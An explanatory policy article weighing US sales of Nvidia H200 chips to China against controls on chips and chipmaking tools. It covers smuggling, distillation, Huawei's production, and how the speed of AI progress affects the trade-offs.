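Reopening sales does not seem to reverse China's move toward domestic chips. In August 2025, a month after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese authorities asked publicly owned computing centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic producers, according to Brussels Report. Alibaba released its own advanced AI chip in early 2026 while it waited for H200s.

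### What Chinese buyers did when sales were open

Chinese companies' behaviour contradicts Huang's statement that China has all the chips it needs. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per accelerator, including the rest of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

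ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. The cards' combined list price is above $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. The orders suggest that Chinese developers still value Nvidia's software and hardware highly, although orders can be cancelled and Beijing could block the deliveries.

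The Chinese government was the main obstacle to sales. McGuire wrote in 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to win access to better chips. That explanation became less convincing after Washington approved the H200 and Beijing restricted it too. Feith suggests that some officials may want to force developers to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwell chips or may know that companies already get better hardware through smuggling and foreign data centres.

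Beijing's restrictions weaken the predictions of both supporters and opponents of sales. If Beijing allows only a few H200s into the country, China will not become dependent on Nvidia or receive millions of the chips. The American decision still matters because Beijing could quickly relax its limits if Huawei fell short of its expectations, and the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong would be nearby.

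### How Chinese models stay close with fewer chips

Supporters of sales often argue that the quality of Chinese models proves the controls achieve little. Brookings notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba developed highly capable models that became popular internationally in 2025 despite the restrictions. If Chinese companies can do this with few chips, selling them more may seem harmless.

Chinese AI companies had more computing power than Chinese factories could provide. Feith cites an estimate that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of China's total computing power. Chinese companies also bought weakened Nvidia chips legally and rented servers abroad. Their success shows what they could do under leaky controls, and is weaker evidence of what they could do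 under an effective ban.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country can train a leading model with fewer chips than the United States has, as long as it has enough in one place. CSIS judged that China could match a training cluster of about 100,000 accelerators, but that Chinese developers would still be able to run fewer experiments and serve fewer users.

Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's owner has already done much of the trial and error, so training the copy takes far less computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Chinese labs have used thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models.

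Anthropic published Amodei's estimate that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but cannot by itself make them match or surpass American models. In another paper, Anthropic attributes Chinese developers' success to talent, distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it sells the models that others copy, but the reasoning about computing costs is sound.

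Distillation narrows the gap in quality by copying another model's abilities, but a company still needs accelerators to run the resulting model, and serving twice as many users takes roughly twice the capacity. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. Feith reports similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent.

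H200 sales would therefore probably affect Chinese AI. Their immediate effect would probably be greater on the number of experiments and users than on the quality of the best model. If American companies blocked distillation, Chinese developers would have to do more of the training themselves, so extra chips would matter even more.

### Four combinations of chip and tool policy

Governments can treat finished chips and chipmaking tools differently. Feith summarises the difference as computing power today and production capacity tomorrow.

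| Policy | Likely effect on China | Main defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Sell chips and tools | More computing power now and more domestic production later | The Chinese government |
| Sell chips, withhold tools | More computing power now, less domestic production later | The Trump administration, for chips up to the H200's level |
| Withhold chips, sell tools | Less computing power now, more domestic production later | Few as a deliberate policy |
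| Withhold chips and tools | Less computing power now and less domestic production later | Feith, McGuire, Anthropic |

The dependence argument best supports selling chips while withholding chipmaking tools. If SMIC and CXMT cannot expand, Chinese developers will need Nvidia for longer, and Washington will keep some leverage. The Trump administration partly follows this approach. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for stronger controls on tools and their components, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official who licenses H200s, has opposed sending American machines to China even to expand a South Korean plant.

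The administration would not say it is selling advanced chips, because it still refuses to license Blackwells. The plan also called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. Whether H200 sales contradict the plan depends on whether "advanced" means close to Nvidia's best chips or better than China's best.

Some want to withhold both accelerators and chipmaking tools. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei called for tighter controls on both in July 2026. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott said of advanced chips going to China that the "door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix. The House's defence bill is less strict, because it would apparently allow H200 licences.

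Withholding AI chips while selling chipmaking tools is hard to justify as a way to weaken China's chip industry. Denying Chinese developers Nvidia's products gives Huawei a protected market, and Huawei's suppliers can still buy the machines to serve that market. American and allied policy came close to this in 2023 and 2024, when Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips while ASML shipped record numbers of immersion scanners to China. This combination resulted more from disagreements among the allies and slow rule-making than from a plan.

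China's government wants access to both chipmaking equipment and AI accelerators. Its foreign ministry describes the American restrictions as coercion, but its own limits on H200s show that it wants the freedom to buy chips more than the chips themselves. A commentary in Fortune also rejects chip controls and recommends that the United States focus on research, investment and energy.

### How the speed of AI progress changes the answer

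ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, describes the dispute as one about timing, specifically how soon AI transforms the economy and warfare and how many chips China can make by then.

Anthropic expects such systems by 2028. On that schedule, Huawei would have had only two years to increase production, so any slowdown that H200 sales caused in its later growth would come too late to matter. China could use a million H200s sold in 2026 throughout the decisive period. Tool controls would matter less, because most of their effect comes after 2028.

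Brookings assumes the opposite, that AI far beyond human ability is not close. If so, a temporary lead in computing power is worth less, and the United States should care more about which companies supply the world's largest chip market in the 2030s. The H200s would also lose value quickly. McGuire notes that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a cluster large enough for such a run in 2026 would provide less than 6% of the computing power needed for one in 2028.

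Slow progress does not always make sales safe. CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of accelerators by 2030 if current trends continue, so China would need far more production capacity than it has now. Withholding chipmaking tools would then matter more than withholding chips. Chip sales would help the United States only if they slowed Huawei's work on software and chip designs enough to offset the computing power they gave China.

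Recent progress supports the shorter schedule. Feith cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful these systems may soon become. Its hacking abilities led the company to restrict access to it in 2026. The sooner such abilities arrive, the less time there is for the loss of customers to affect Huawei, whereas H200s are useful as soon as a data centre switches them on.
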